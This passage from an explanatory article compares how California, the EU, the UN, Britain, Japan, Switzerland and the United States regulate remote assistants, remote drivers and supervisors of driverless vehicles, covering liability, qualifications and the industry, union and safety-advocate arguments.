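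Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, also dates the emergency provisions to 1 July. California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry paying passengers, has not changed its separate rules.

The intermediate sanctions may prove as important as the rules on staff. In 2023 the DMV had to negotiate the halving of Cruise's fleet because its only formal powers were to suspend or revoke the permit. It had used those powers against only two companies since 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. If a control room cannot cope, the department can now limit the number of cars until the company has fixed the problem, or require a person back on board.

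### Who answers for an error in California

In California, police officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a vehicle in autonomous mode appears to break a traffic rule. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer considered the vehicle's behaviour dangerous. The DMV can then demand data or restrict the company's permit. The regulation attaches no fine to the notice, although *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) described it as a power to cite the company for moving violations.

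If an assistant's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus in California, the company would receive the notice and the assistant would not, because the ADS was driving. It seems right to hold the company responsible, since it chose the question, trained the assistant and decided how much weight the car gives to an answer, and it can change all three.

The notice does not fit a remote driver, because the ADS is not performing the driving task while that person controls the car. The regulation defines a driver as the person who drives or physically controls the vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode, which suggests that the remote driver would be personally responsible for a traffic offence. A company that tests vehicles must show that it can pay five million dollars in damages. The rules do not divide that cost between the company and its employee.

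### Four other approaches

The EU's rules cover vehicle approval. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets technical requirements for the ADS of fully automated vehicles. It defines a "remote intervention operator" as a person outside the vehicle who may, for example, deactivate the ADS, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, or confirm a manoeuvre the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary. The operator may not drive. A manufacturer needs such an operator only if its safety concept relies on one. Member states decide how vehicles may operate on their roads, so Germany can require a technical supervisor even for a vehicle with European approval.

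The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems specifies even less, defining only one remote function, remote termination. UN vehicle regulations cover vehicle approval, while each country decides who must staff a control room. A manufacturer could therefore meet common technical requirements and still need different control-room staff in each country.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places responsibility on companies. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody monitors the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. For journeys without a responsible person on board, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must detect and respond to problems. Control-room staff work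 for this operator, which is a business such as a robotaxi company.

The Act leaves the details of operator licensing to regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026. Companies that withhold safety information from the authorities, or give them false safety information, commit an offence, and so can the managers responsible. An injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

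Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022 to allow "specified automated operation", meaning driverless operation under conditions that prefectural police authorities have approved. The change took effect in April 2023. The company that holds the permit must place a supervisor in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring site. A remote supervisor must check throughout the trip that the monitoring equipment works and end the operation immediately if it does not.

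After an accident, the Japanese supervisor must alert the fire service, which runs the ambulances, and send staff to the scene. Koopman found no sign that Cruise made such a call after its collision. The Japanese supervisor does not need a driving licence, because the law does not treat the role as driving. The role therefore requires fewer formal qualifications than that of a Californian assistant, but carries more specific duties after a crash.

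Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving has been in force since 1 March 2025. It permits driverless vehicles only on routes that the authorities have approved, and only if an operator in a control centre monitors them. Germany also requires a human supervisor and limits permission to particular roads. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries under general Swiss traffic law, so a victim does not have to prove that the operator made a mistake.

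The table compares California's two roles with those in the European regulation as adopted in 2022, the British Act as passed in 2024 and the Japanese law as it took effect in 2023.

| | California: assistant | California: remote driver | EU: remote intervention operator | Britain: no-user-in-charge operator | Japan: supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone watch continuously? | No, though the company monitors the link and vehicle status | Yes, in order to drive | No, and the role is optional | No; watching for immediate intervention would mean the vehicle is not autonomous | Yes, but the monitoring equipment rather than the traffic |
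| What may the person do? | Advise, set new goals, order a stop | Steer, brake, accelerate, immobilise | Confirm a manoeuvre, request a safe stop, deactivate | Detect and respond to problems, through staff | End the operation, respond to accidents |
| May the person drive? | No | Yes | No | Not while the vehicle travels autonomously | Not in this role |
| Qualifications | Licence, training | Permit, three years with a licence, clean record, training | Left to manufacturers and national law | Licence for the company; rules for staff left to regulations | Training by the company; no driving licence |
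| How fast? | 30 seconds for emergency calls; no limit for vehicles' requests | The same | No fixed response time | Left to regulations | Immediately if the equipment fails |
| Who answers for errors? | The company | Probably the driver for traffic offences; the company for its permit | The manufacturer for approval; otherwise national law | The self-driving entity for driving, the operator for oversight | The permit holder, with some duties on the supervisor personally |

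The British arrangement deals best with errors that have several causes. If an assistant gives a wrong answer because the software's question was confusing, the regulator can act against both the company that runs the control room and the company that built the software. In Germany and Japan, the named supervisor has personal legal duties. These can make the supervisor more careful, but they can also direct attention to that person when the cause was a poor display or a shortage of staff. Britain's approach will work only if the regulations clearly divide responsibility between the two companies.

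### The lack of federal rules in the United States

No US federal standard sets qualifications, working hours or response times for remote assistants. Senator Markey has said he is working on a bill and has urged NHTSA to investigate. For now, an assistant in Michigan who advises a car in Texas is subject to whatever rules the company and the states set.

NHTSA regulates vehicles and equipment, and has dealt with remote assistance mainly after something has gone wrong. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and supervises recalls, as it did with Waymo's school-bus violations. For nearly a decade it has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but according to Inside Global Tech, it neither approves nor comments on them. The federal agency for lorry and bus safety, FMCSA, asked in 2023 whether rules for commercial drivers should also apply to remote assistants.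 Such rules would matter most for a company like Aurora, whose lorries cross state borders.

Federal law could also limit what California can require. States license drivers and regulate traffic, but they may not set their own standards for aspects of vehicle design that a federal standard already covers. Inside Global Tech suggests that federal law might override California's requirements for a two-way voice device and for a light inside the car that shows when the automation is on. The rules on training and licensing staff seem safer because they concern people. The requirement for a stop command could be disputed, since an assistant can use the command only if the vehicle has equipment to carry it out.

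### How much to regulate assistants

The industry mainly argues that an assistant does not drive. If the ADS stays responsible for avoiding collisions, a long driving record is little evidence of how well somebody can tell a parked lorry from a queue. Companies also want to change their tools and procedures as the software improves, which would be difficult if a regulation specified every screen. California largely accepted these arguments. It defines assistants much as the industry does, lets companies design their own courses and requires only that they have a method for updating their tools.

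During the drafting, the DMV also dropped a requirement that lorry companies submit every route and local road they would use, because companies argued that this would become unmanageable as they grew. Kodiak Robotics, a developer of driverless lorries, had reason to welcome the adopted rules, since they ended the state's ban on its vehicles. It said that the rules provided regulatory clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

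The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, have vowed legal action. The union supported bills to require a trained human on board heavy automated lorries, but California's governor vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024. It is concerned about jobs as well as safety. On safety, it argues that a person on board can deal with a fire, a burst tyre or a lost connection, while a person in a control room often can't. Stricter qualifications for remote staff would not answer that objection, but they would affect a separate labour dispute over whether companies may move supervision to countries with lower wages.

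Safety advocates have a better argument for regulating assistants in particular. Koopman and Markey both doubt the premise that assistance cannot cause harm, and the Austin case supports them. The consequences of an assistant's answer depend on the situation in which the car uses it, not on the assistant's job title. On this view, assistants who can let a vehicle proceed into danger need standards closer to those for remote drivers.

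This argument is convincing for fatigue, sobriety and tests of skill. A tired or drunk assistant can misread a picture as easily as a tired or drunk driver. The argument is less convincing for the three-year licence and the clean driving record, which are indirect signs of ability. A test that shows assistants recorded scenes, including some where the car's diagnosis is wrong, would measure the relevant skill directly. California already requires an assessment for each type of request, so the DMV could ask for the results without writing a new rule.

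The companies' objections to publishing request rates don't apply to a confidential report to the DMV that uses common definitions. The DMV can request information after an incident, but a regular record of waiting times and wrong answers would let it notice that a control room's performance is getting worse before a car blocks an ambulance. The companies already log this data and could include it in their monthly and quarterly reports.
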